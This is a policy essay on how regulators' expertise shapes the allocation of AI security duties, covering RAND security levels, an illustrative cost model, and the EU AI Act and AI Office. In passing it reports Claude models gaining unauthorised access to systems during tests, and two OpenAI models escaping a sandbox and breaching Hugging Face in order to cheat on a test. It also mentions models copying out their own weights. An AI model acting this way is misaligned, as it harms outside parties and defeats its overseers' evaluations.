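# How public regulators' technical expertise affects the allocation of security duties to AI developers

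## Security duties, kinds of rule, and why a regulator's knowledge matters

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Criminals and foreign governments would like to steal their software, some customers use their products to attack other people's computers, and AI agents they run have broken into outside systems. Governments have started to respond with security duties, which are obligations to prevent, detect or report attacks on a system or carried out with it, or to repair the damage.

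Under any security duty, someone has to decide which attackers the developer must withstand, choose the defences, run them, check that they work, and step in when an attacker is too strong for a private firm. A government can give some of these jobs to its own officials and leave the rest to the developer or other companies.

Officials' technical knowledge affects where that line falls. An agency that cannot tell a good defence from a useless one is poorly placed to order a particular defence. That is a reason to leave the choice to the company, which at least understands its own systems. But somebody still has to judge whether the company chose seriously, and an agency without expertise cannot do that either.

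### What there is to secure

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from RAND, an American research organisation with long ties to national security work, concentrated on weights for this reason. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas RAND used an estimate that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief avoids the training cost and also escapes whatever restrictions and monitoring the developer had built around the model. However, weights run to terabytes, so the defender can notice them being copied out more easily than a stolen document.

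RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the same analysis to training methods and ideas, which lack the bulk of model weights and can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A rival can also sometimes get much of the weights' value without obtaining them, through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. In a joint cybersecurity advisory of September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this with billions of tokens drawn from American models.

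Attackers also use AI models. In a September threat report, Anthropic (2026) described cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which attackers used Claude. The company thought new exploits were a smaller danger than the faster pace of every stage of an intrusion, which lets attackers cover more ground with fewer resources. Developers can be victims too. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model.

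Outside systems also need protection from the developer's own agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic was evaluating the models without their usual cyber safeguards, and a misconfiguration in a contractor's test environment had left them connected to the internet. Days later the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online during tests in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic later conceded that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

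Theft harms the developer as well as the public, so the developer has some reason of its own to prevent it. But when a customer misuses a model or an agent breaks into a stranger's server, outsiders suffer most of the harm.

### Five tasks and a thief with a state behind it

Security work at a developer consists of five tasks: defining the threat, choosing the defences, operating them, testing them, and responding to attacks that exceed the company's capabilities. The theft of model weights by a foreign state is a good example because it makes all five tasks difficult and RAND has built a scale for it.

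RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It compiled 38 ways to obtain model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery, and asked the experts how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. RAND then defined a security level for each class, SL1 to SL5, and listed the measures it considered the minimum for each level.

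| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some of the measures RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs; untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews, round-the-clock security staff |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Access to weights only through restricted software, an insider-threat programme, elite outside testers, two independent layers of security |
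| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while SL5 requires only that someone could plausibly claim this about the system.

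Governments have the clearest advantage in defining the threat. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a nonprofit task force of company and government specialists, describes the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. A company has few ways to check such a description. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew about had never become public, so a company that reasons from published cases will underestimate what it faces. RAND's experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers could do but disagreed about what states could do. Some senior security professionals did not know of certain state tools, or presumed them infeasible.

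Choosing defences gets harder for the same reason. Experts' views converged significantly on SL1 and SL2. On SL4 and SL5, they ranged from the view that SL3 measures would stop anyone to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. Some experts insisted that the number of people with access to the weights must fall to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or unworkable. The most contested measures were those that would reduce productivity the most, and a developer's interests are also most likely to differ from the public's on these measures. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes data centres that aim at SL5 and have limited connectivity and fixed software. Some defences also have to be chosen years in advance. Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial AI chips do not yet have all the protections SL5 needs, that chip makers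 leave physical attacks out of their threat models, and that new hardware features take years to develop.

The company is mostly responsible for operating the defences, since it owns the machines and employs the people. Vetting those people is the exception. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of background checks and monitoring, which they call the closest a private company can feasibly get to a government clearance. They leave open whether this is enough, or whether companies will need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal authority.

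Testing requires people who can attack as the adversary would. RAND asks for elite outside testers at SL3 and, at SL4, for experience in dealing with intelligence agencies, which people mostly gain by working for a government. Access matters as much as skill. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reported the view of Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, that neither company was fully at SL3 and that both would benefit from classified threat assessments. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without seeing its internal systems. That objection is fair, but Anthropic's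 own risk report of August 2026 had placed sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said that no frontier developer met that standard.

The remaining duty is responding to attacks beyond a company's means. RAND's catalogue of attack methods includes armed break-in and military takeover, which a private security team is plainly unsuited to stop. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not currently possible and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) places the need for state help slightly lower, from the high end of SL4. Neither work settles what that help would consist of. RAND covered only measures that companies can take, and left out both government action and what to do after a model is stolen.

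So even a highly capable company cannot fully defend itself against a state on its own. A given regulator may not be able to fill the gap, because intelligence agencies tend to hold the relevant knowledge, and the regulator may have no more access to it than the company has.

### Three kinds of rule

A government can use three kinds of rule to write a security duty into law. A prescriptive rule names the measures a company must take, such as keeping a model's weights on machines with no internet connection. A performance-based rule sets a result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. It might require that a test team with a specified skill level and budget fail to extract the weights in six months of trying. A management-based rule requires a company to write, follow and update its own risk plan.

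Cary Coglianese and David Lazer gave the standard account of when each kind of rule is suitable in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). They divided a company's activity into three stages, planning, acting and output, and matched one kind of rule to each. If the regulated companies are similar enough that the regulator can name a measure that works for all of them, it can use a prescriptive rule, which they call technology-based. If the regulator can measure the result at reasonable cost, it can use a performance-based rule, which lets each company choose the cheapest way to achieve that result. If the regulator can do neither, it can still require companies to plan. Their examples were food safety, industrial accidents and toxic pollution. A food processor must work out for itself where contamination could enter its production line and how to control it at those points.

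Neither condition holds well for theft by a state. Frontier developers are few and use similar hardware, which favours common measures, but experts do not agree on what those measures should be. The result is also hard to observe. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, so an absence of known thefts is weak evidence of safety. That leaves management-based rules. For theft by ordinary criminals, however, experts agree on a list of measures that an official could simply prescribe. One statute could sensibly prescribe these basic measures and require developers to plan for the rest.

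RAND faced a version of this problem when it designed its security levels. A company can follow every instruction in an overly flexible framework and still be insecure, while an overly prescriptive framework can distract it from its actual weak points. RAND leaned toward the prescriptive side but stated that its lists were not a compliance standard.

Specific rules also go out of date. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) examined laws that use the computing power spent on training to decide which models they cover. This measure made sense while larger training runs were the main source of new abilities, but it fits less well once companies also get gains by letting models reason for longer when they answer. Caputo relied on reports that larger training runs had stopped producing gains, which he acknowledged were disputed, but the argument holds even if they are wrong.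 Any rule that names a technical quantity relies on an assumption about the technology, and someone has to notice when that assumption fails. Prescriptive rules therefore require expertise both to write and to keep current.

### Who holds the information, and who pays

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell examined the related question of when the state should set safety requirements in advance and when it should let companies choose their own precautions and pay for any harm afterwards. Letting a company decide has an advantage when it knows more than the regulator about the risk and the cost of reducing it, because a poorly informed regulator will require too much, too little or the wrong thing. But the company may decide badly if it lacks the money to pay for all the harm it causes, or if victims may never manage to sue it. Shavell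 also considered the administrative cost of each system.

These considerations conflict for a frontier developer. The developer knows its own network far better than any official does. But a stolen model could do more damage than any company could pay for, and the victim of an attack may never learn which model the attacker used. The developer's knowledge does the public little good if the company has no reason to act on it. The developer may not even know more than officials about defending against a state attacker, since some of the relevant information is classified and the company has never seen it.

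### An illustration with invented numbers

The following made-up figures show how a regulator's knowledge affects its choice between requiring a specific security measure and letting the company choose one.

Suppose a breach costs society 100, of which the developer bears 20. With no further defences, the chance of a breach is 50%. Two security measures each cost 15. The right one cuts that chance to 10%, and the wrong one has no effect. The developer knows which is which.

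Without regulation, the developer does nothing, because the measure costs 15 and reduces its own expected loss by only 0.4 × 20 = 8. The expected social loss is then 0.5 × 100 = 50. With the right measure, it would be 15 + 0.1 × 100 = 25, so the measure is socially worthwhile. A developer that bore more than 37.5 of the damage would buy the measure without being required to, which is Shavell's point about who pays.

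Now let a regulator order a measure, and let q be the probability that it names the right one. The loss is 25 if it succeeds and 15 + 50 = 65 if it fails, so the expected loss is

25q + 65(1 − q) = 65 − 40q.

Ordering a measure beats doing nothing only if q is above 0.375. A regulator that can only guess between the two measures (q = 0.5) reduces the loss from 50 to 45, which is still far above 25.

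Suppose instead that the developer must write its own plan. It can submit a sham, which costs 2 to produce and leaves the chance of a breach where it was, for a loss of 52. The regulator sees through the sham with probability v and then forces the right measure. If the 2 already spent counts toward the 15, the loss in that case is 25. The expected loss is

52(1 − v) + 25v = 52 − 27v.

Leaving the choice to the developer also takes expertise on the regulator's part. The guessing regulator should do so only if the resulting loss, 52 − 27v, is below 45, which requires v to exceed 7/27, or about 0.26. Below that figure, an order that is right half the time does less harm than requiring plans the regulator cannot evaluate well. If v is close to zero, the planning rule is worse than no rule, because the loss is about 52 and the paperwork adds to it while barely improving security.

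For other values of q, the planning rule does better than the order when v exceeds (40q − 13)/27. That threshold is roughly 0.56 for a regulator that names the right measure 70% of the time, and about 0.85 for one that is right 90% of the time.

Without a penalty, a developer would submit a sham plan. An undetected sham costs it 2 plus an expected 10 for its share of the damage, or 12 in total. If the agency detects the sham, the developer's costs rise to 17, the same as for an honest plan from the start, so it loses nothing by trying. A fine for shams can make honesty less expensive. If the chance of detection, v, is 0.26, a fine of 15 is enough, but if v is 0.05, the fine has to exceed 95. Heavy penalties can therefore make up for some missing expertise, though an agency that judges plans badly will also fine honest ones, which this calculation leaves out.

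The model also assumes that a regulator that detects a sham measure can get the right one put in its place, but at SL5 there may be no agreed right measure to require. It treats q and v as separate, although the same engineers would probably raise both. It omits performance-based rules because they depend on observing the result, which can barely be observed here, since a period without a breach occurs half the time with no defence and nine times in ten with the right one.

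### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of reasoning to frontier AI and recommends how regulation should change over time. It distinguishes high-level principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure, from specific rules, such as a requirement to test models by a set protocol. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce than principles, but they become outdated sooner and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends that governments start mainly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and urgently build up the regulator's own capacity. As knowledge improves, the regime should probably become more rule-based. The paper allows for exceptions from the outset, because the right level of detail varies between requirements.

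Schuett and colleagues state seven assumptions behind this approach: the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly; many safety practices are immature; developers are best placed to improve them; developers' incentives do not match the public interest; regulators have limited expertise and access to information; regulators are nonetheless better placed to assess what companies do than to set detailed rules; and developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. If these assumptions are wrong, they say, an approach that relies more on rules might be preferable.

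The proposal depends most on the sixth assumption, which in the terms of the illustration is that v is high enough relative to q. That seems plausible for much technical work, where recognising a bad answer is easier than producing a good one. It is less obviously true of security, where a plan can read well and still fail at a point it doesn't cover. The proposal also depends on its third recommendation, because a government that adopts the principles without building the capacity will have loose duties and nobody able to tell whether a company has met them.

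### Supervision

The close oversight that Schuett and colleagues want has an established form called supervision, in which officials oversee a company continuously, can see inside it and have discretion to act on what they find. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, traces it to the oversight of banks. Supervisors can read internal documents, interview employees at any level and look at new products before launch. They can then give informal advice, demand changes, impose a delay or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. For frontier AI, Wills suggests a law that bars companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision.

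This kind of access is attractive because officials learn on the job. They do not have to anticipate every risk in a written rule, and they can find out about model abilities that a company has not announced or how it uses its models internally. In the illustration, this access should raise v first, and q later as officials see what works at several companies.

Wills lists several drawbacks of giving supervisors discretion. It is in tension with the rule of law and can lead to arbitrary or biased decisions. Companies may not know how to comply. Supervisors may use their powers too vigorously and hold back useful innovation. They may also become too deferential. This is a mild form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, sometimes only because it relies on that industry's knowledge. Higher salaries in the industry make this more likely. Officials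 who hold companies' secrets also become targets themselves. According to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), officials suspect hackers tied to China of using AI tools to get into several US government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. A regulator that collected every developer's security plans in one place could therefore make those developers less secure.

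Wills's full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore reserves supervision for cases where no other approach can meet the objective, the objective matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. The last condition depends on the regulator's expertise. Wills recommends supervision for fields in which companies know more than the state, but also says that agencies need enough expertise to engage meaningfully with developers. These positions are compatible if supervisors start with modest expertise and build on it. An agency that starts with none may adopt the companies' view of their own safety.

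### How an agency gets expertise

An agency that lacks the necessary knowledge has several ways to get it, each with its own weakness.

- Special pay. A legislature can exempt technical posts from civil-service salary scales. Wills doubts that governments will match industry pay and thinks they must also offer public purpose and real decision-making authority. John Nay and Troy Paredes, in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, urge agencies to hire computer scientists and AI researchers from companies and universities. Both work for Norm Ai, an AI company, and their main aim is to make regulation more hospitable to AI, though the case for having engineers on staff holds for stricter purposes too.
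- Industry fees. Charging the regulated companies can fund specialists without a yearly fight over the budget. It also ties the agency's income to those companies.
- Secondment. Staff on loan from industry or from another public body bring current knowledge. They may also bring divided loyalties, and they go home.
- Contractors. An agency can buy skills for a particular job quickly, but unless its own staff work alongside the contractors, little remains when the contract ends.
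- Compelled information. A legal power to demand documents, test results and interviews narrows the gap with the company, provided someone at the agency can make sense of what arrives.
- Accredited auditors. The agency approves private firms to do the checking, an idea that some private governance proposals take much further. It still has to know enough to tell a good auditor from an obliging one.

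A government may also keep its experts in a technical authority, a public body that advises the regulator but does not make or enforce rules. This arrangement suits threats from states particularly well, because the people who understand those threats already work for intelligence agencies, but it adds a step between the officials who have the expertise and those who can give orders.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

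If expertise shapes the allocation of duties, agencies with more expertise should keep more of the five tasks, or at least the harder ones, and agencies with less should hand them over to developers. Finding that pattern in a real case would not prove that expertise caused it, because there are four other possible explanations.

Politics is the most obvious other influence on how security duties are allocated. A government that wants its AI companies to grow may leave security to them however skilled its officials are, and a government under public pressure may impose detailed duties its officials barely understand. Cases where expertise and political will diverge, such as an expert agency with no powers, help separate their effects.

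Haste can produce the same mismatch. After a serious attack, ministers want an order within days, and an agency may copy a list of familiar measures because it has no time to devise better ones. If haste explains the detailed rules, the agency will probably loosen them once the emergency passes, even with the same staff. Revisions will probably follow new hires or new information if they happen because the agency has learned more.

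An agency can take on only the tasks its statute allows. If it has no power to enter a company's premises, it will not test the company's defences, however skilled its engineers are. It then matters whether the legislature withheld the power because it doubted the agency's competence or for an unrelated reason, such as a constitutional division of authority.

The last explanation reverses cause and effect, so that delegation leads to a lack of expertise. Delegation means letting a company's own staff or a private body carry out checks that legally belong to the regulator. An agency may delegate because it lacks skill. But officials who no longer do the checks get no practice at them, good engineers have less reason to join, and after some years the agency can't take the work back. Someone who saw only the result, a weak agency with companies doing its job, might conclude that the weakness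 came first. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing whether the agency had the skill before it delegated the work, and whether it recovered any after taking some back.

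## The European Union: binding rules and a small technical office

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 and made a new AI Office within the European Commission, the EU's executive, responsible for enforcing it against general-purpose models. Because the Office was new, it had no existing inspectors who could have lost their skills while companies did the checking, so any shortage of expertise there was not caused by delegating checks to companies. The EU is a useful first case because it has strong legal powers but few specialists.

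Article 55 of the EU AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" four duties beyond those that apply to every provider. They must test their models, including by attacking them; assess and reduce large-scale risks; record and report serious incidents; and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not specify which attackers providers must protect against or which defences they must use.

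The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) to train a model. A company can meet the four duties by following a code of practice. Otherwise, it must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of meeting them.

The Commission published that code in July 2025. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security part, and Meta did not sign.

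### The developer names its attackers

Commitment 6 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the theft and unauthorised release of models. Each signatory first writes a Security Goal, which states the attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover insiders, non-state outside attackers, and any other attackers the developer expects, given what its current and future models can do.

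The glossary sets the minimum strength of outside attackers at roughly that of ten experienced professionals who work for several months with up to €1 million and good existing tools, but start with no access to the company. Insiders include disgruntled employees, industrial spies who got themselves hired, and AI models that try to copy out their own weights. This set of attackers is close to the one RAND assigned to SL3.

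This attacker has far fewer resources than a top state operation, for which the draft SL5 standard assumes a hundred times as many people and about a thousand times the money. A signatory may have to count foreign states among the "other expected threat actors", but the chapter does not describe what a state can do, so the developer has to estimate that itself. For nuclear reactors, by contrast, the regulator describes the attacker.

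The developer then chooses its defences, starting from a list in Appendix 4. Each entry pairs an objective with a measure. For example, a developer keeps a secure register of the devices and places that hold the weights so that it can account for every copy. Other measures include multifactor authentication, encryption of at least 256-bit strength, access reviews at least every six months, limits on how fast data can leave, background checks on staff who could reach the weights, and sealed environments (sandboxes) that stop a model from acting on outside systems.

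A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective if it explains the substitution to the AI Office. It may also phase in the defences as a model becomes more capable. The appendix is therefore prescriptive by default and performance-based for developers who choose other measures, while the Security Goal works like a management-based rule.

Finally, the developer needs assurance that the defences work. The appendix calls for frequent red-teaming, in which friendly attackers try to break in, along with rewards for outsiders who report flaws, integrity tests of personnel and a security team that watches for intrusions. It calls for regular independent reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate". A company that is confident in its security staff can read this as permission to skip the outside review, and a company whose staff are weak may not realise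 it. RAND's list for SL3 includes elite outside testers without this condition.

Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model, so the exemption makes sense. But the developer is the first to compare the two models' abilities.

### What the Office can refuse

The five security tasks divide as follows.

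| Task | Developer | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the threat | Writes the Security Goal, above the Code's minimum | Reads the goal and can dispute its adequacy |
| Choosing the defences | Adopts the listed measures or justifies equivalents | Can dispute whether an equivalent meets the objective |
| Operating them | Does all of it, including staff vetting | No role |
| Testing them | Runs red-teaming and bug bounties; hires reviewers if its own expertise falls short | Receives available review reports; can evaluate the model |
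| Responding to attacks beyond the company's means | Runs its own incident response and reports serious breaches | Receives reports and can seek restrictions on the model; has no assigned role in repelling an attack |

The Office does not approve models before release. A signatory sends the Office a Model Report that sets out the Security Goal, the defences, the reasons for any substitutions, and how the defences as a whole compare with outside guidance such as RAND's. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it files an interim version. The Office will therefore often read about a model's security after customers have started using it.

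The Office will not always see a developer's full security case, because signatories may redact what their national security laws require them to withhold. If an American developer had received classified briefings on foreign intelligence services, it might have to redact the part of its security case that relies on those briefings, and the Office could then know less about the most important attackers than about any others.

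Because the Code is voluntary, departing from it does not in itself breach the Act. When the Office objects to a Security Goal or a substitute measure, it has to argue that the protection is not "adequate" under Article 55. A competent engineer could make that argument about a substitute encryption system from the documents. If a Security Goal leaves out a foreign state, however, the Office would have to show that the developer should have expected that state to attack, and a civil regulator may not know enough about the threat to do so.

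### Powers in force since August 2026

Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely in the meantime on alerts from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission did not announce the appointment of the panel's 60 members until 1 June 2026, two months before its enforcement powers began, in the press release *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026).

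Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents and information. It can also evaluate a model itself if the documents don't let it judge compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. For an evaluation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials request as much access to the weights, source code and hosting infrastructure as the provider's own employees have. Officials can also appoint outside experts, after checking whether they had contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months.

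They can also require the provider to switch off logging of their activity, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation. This keeps the company from learning which tests to prepare for, but it also weakens a defence against insiders. Under Appendix 4, developers are supposed to raise an alert when anyone copies weights to an unmanaged device. Such alerts are meant to catch insiders, including those in the position of an evaluator with employee-level access and no logs. The regulation does require the Commission to assess outside experts' security before appointing them. An agency needs good security engineers to use this power without creating a new way for attackers to get in.

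Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation and copyright. It does not mention Article 55, which contains the cybersecurity duty. This power is narrower than the general power to make providers comply with their obligations that Christoph (2026) describes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Commission can also request specific mitigation measures, but only after its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level.

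So an official who spots a weak defence in a Model Report can't simply order the company to fix it under that provision. The Office must first evaluate the model, which requires people who can carry out or at least supervise an evaluation. The Commission does have other options. If a provider offers commitments in a formal dialogue, the Commission can make them binding. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate", though taking a model off the market is a drastic response to a badly designed access control. The implementing regulation also allows urgent interim measures on a preliminary finding of infringement.

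The Commission can fine providers that breach the cybersecurity duty. The EU AI Act's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that the cap for Alphabet would exceed €9 billion. The Commission must find that the provider infringed the rules intentionally or negligently, and it must take account of commitments made under the Code. To prove negligence in security, it would need to establish what a careful developer would have done, and a company facing a fine of that size will bring its own experts to dispute the Commission's account.

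### How many people, and which people

Reports differ on how many people are available for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. A Commission official told Soares that the AI safety unit had 38 staff, the separate regulation and compliance unit had 34, and the Office as a whole had 145. Before the powers took effect, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The figures may differ because they use different dates and definitions. None of them is close to what the Code's drafters wanted.

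Those drafters were independent experts who chaired the working groups. In a statement published alongside the European Commission's chapter, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for it called for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 for implementing the Act as a whole. They had written the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. For that many companies, 38 staff means between two and a half and seven and a half people per company, who must cover biological weapons, loss of control and manipulation as well as security. The chairs also warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. If the Commission does not raise the threshold or find another way to narrow the group, there will be far fewer staff per company.

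They praised the Office's existing staff but said that urgent deadlines left nobody assigned to monitor developments at the frontier, and proposed a separate foresight unit to do this. They also wanted the Commission to change its recruitment rules and follow the example of the UK's AI Security Institute, which headhunts, pays more and hires faster.

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, describes the problems behind the chairs' complaints. Advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies could earn seven figures. Recruits had to be EU citizens, and there was informal pressure to balance nationalities. Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. At least two of the Office's staff had left for the British institute that year. The Office had more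 than 125 people and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of 2025. It had 145 the following July, which suggests that it recruited fewer than planned or that others left.

The post of lead scientific adviser took longest to fill. Applications closed in December 2024, but the European Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, only as enforcement began, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Abate will support the testing and evaluation of models.

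The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* describes about 40 contract positions across the safety and compliance units. That would bring the two units to roughly 110, well below the chairs' figure of 200 for the Act. Amendments to the Act in 2026 also added to the Office's work by making it responsible for AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and for AI in the largest online platforms.

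### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, days before the new powers took effect, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. Stan reports that they used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. They did this to cheat on the test they were taking.

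Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from "a company blog post", according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026). The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology firms, told Soares that Europe had responded with "silence".

Under the Code, OpenAI should have reported the incident to the Office. OpenAI had signed the Code, which requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, barring exceptional circumstances. The limit is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The duty covers the whole life of a model, and Recital 115 of the EU AI Act refers to incidents caused by a model's development as well as its use, so an accident during testing is not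 clearly excluded. Benifei's complaint suggests that no report had reached Brussels before the blog post. It does not show that OpenAI missed the deadline, since a company can publish first and still report within five days of finding out.

The Office might not have been able to see the danger earlier. OpenAI had a sandbox, which is one of the measures in Appendix 4, so an official who checked its paperwork against the list would have found the right entry. To find the flaw, someone would have had to attack the sandbox, and even a good tester might have missed it. A Model Report is also due only when a model goes on the market, so a model under test can cause harm before the Office has received any report on it.

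Better expertise would have done little to help the Office learn of the incident sooner. Even with 200 engineers, it would have had to wait for OpenAI to tell it, because the Code provides for reports after an incident but no live view into a company's tests. In July the Office could ask questions but could not compel answers. It now can, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which the chairs had recommended a year earlier. A developer that follows the Code must also submit a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Office's engineers matter a great deal at that stage, because they have to judge whether the explanation is right and the repair sufficient.

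### The first months of enforcement

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The new requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler thought they were less simple than the title suggested. Companies whose models carry systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, which includes the cybersecurity duty.

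Christoph had argued in May that early requests to all the Code's signatories would set a routine baseline and expose gaps before they became accepted practice. A broad round of requests also suits a small staff because the companies do most of the work, though the office still needs people to read the replies.

In early December 2026, these requests were still the latest enforcement step on the public record, and no evaluation, corrective order or fine had been made public. That is weak evidence of a lack of skill, because four months is a short time for such a case. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining powers over large online platforms, yet imposed no fines in the first year. American pressure may also have made the Commission cautious. Soares reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after the Commission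 announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law. But the Commission did announce that fine, so fear of American retaliation does not fully explain the lack of further public action.

### Why developers keep the choices

Part of the reason is that the EU AI Act requires "adequate" protection and lets companies prove it in their own way, so a code written under it could not have been a compulsory list of defences. *Article 56* of the Act adds that a code's measures for managing systemic risks must be proportionate to those risks. This limits how much a code can require, but it doesn't determine who chooses which attacker to defend against or which defences to use. The drafters could have attached a fixed list of defences to each level of model capability, much as RAND attached one to each class of attacker, and still have kept the burden proportionate to the risk.

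The legislature settled the Act's wording in 2024, when the Office was only starting up. Lawmakers may have left companies discretion because they expected the new regulator to be weak, or because the technology was moving fast. The text alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

The people who wrote the Code had relevant expertise. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* states that the AI Office chose the chairs for their knowledge and independence, including the absence of financial interests, and that hundreds of participants from industry, academia and civil society contributed. The drafters were confident enough to specify encryption strength and the interval between access checks. They gave detailed instructions for defending against ordinary criminals and insiders, a subject on which RAND had found experts closer to agreement. They left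 defence against state attackers to the developer, and RAND had found experts far apart on that subject. This pattern is more consistent with limits in what outside experts knew than with a shortage of staff in Brussels.

Industry may have pushed the same way. Developers took part in the drafting and had an obvious interest in flexible requirements. The chairs acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but did not say which provisions these had shaped, so readers cannot tell from the final text how much of it reflects lobbying and how much reflects honest doubt about what works.

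The Office's shortage of experts probably affected who tests the defences more than who chooses them. A regulator with a large team of skilled attackers could have asked for the right to probe every signatory's systems before release. The Code instead relies on each company's own red teams and on reviewers the company hires. It is uncertain whether the shortage caused this, because the Act gives the Commission no general power to approve models in advance, regardless of its staff's expertise.

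The chairs recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years. If the Office grows as planned and a revised Code then describes state attackers or makes outside testing unconditional, with no change to the Act, a lack of expertise will seem to explain why the current Code does neither. If the Office has its hundred specialists and the text doesn't change, the law or the companies will be the more likely explanation.

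## The United Kingdom: a large testing institute without legal powers

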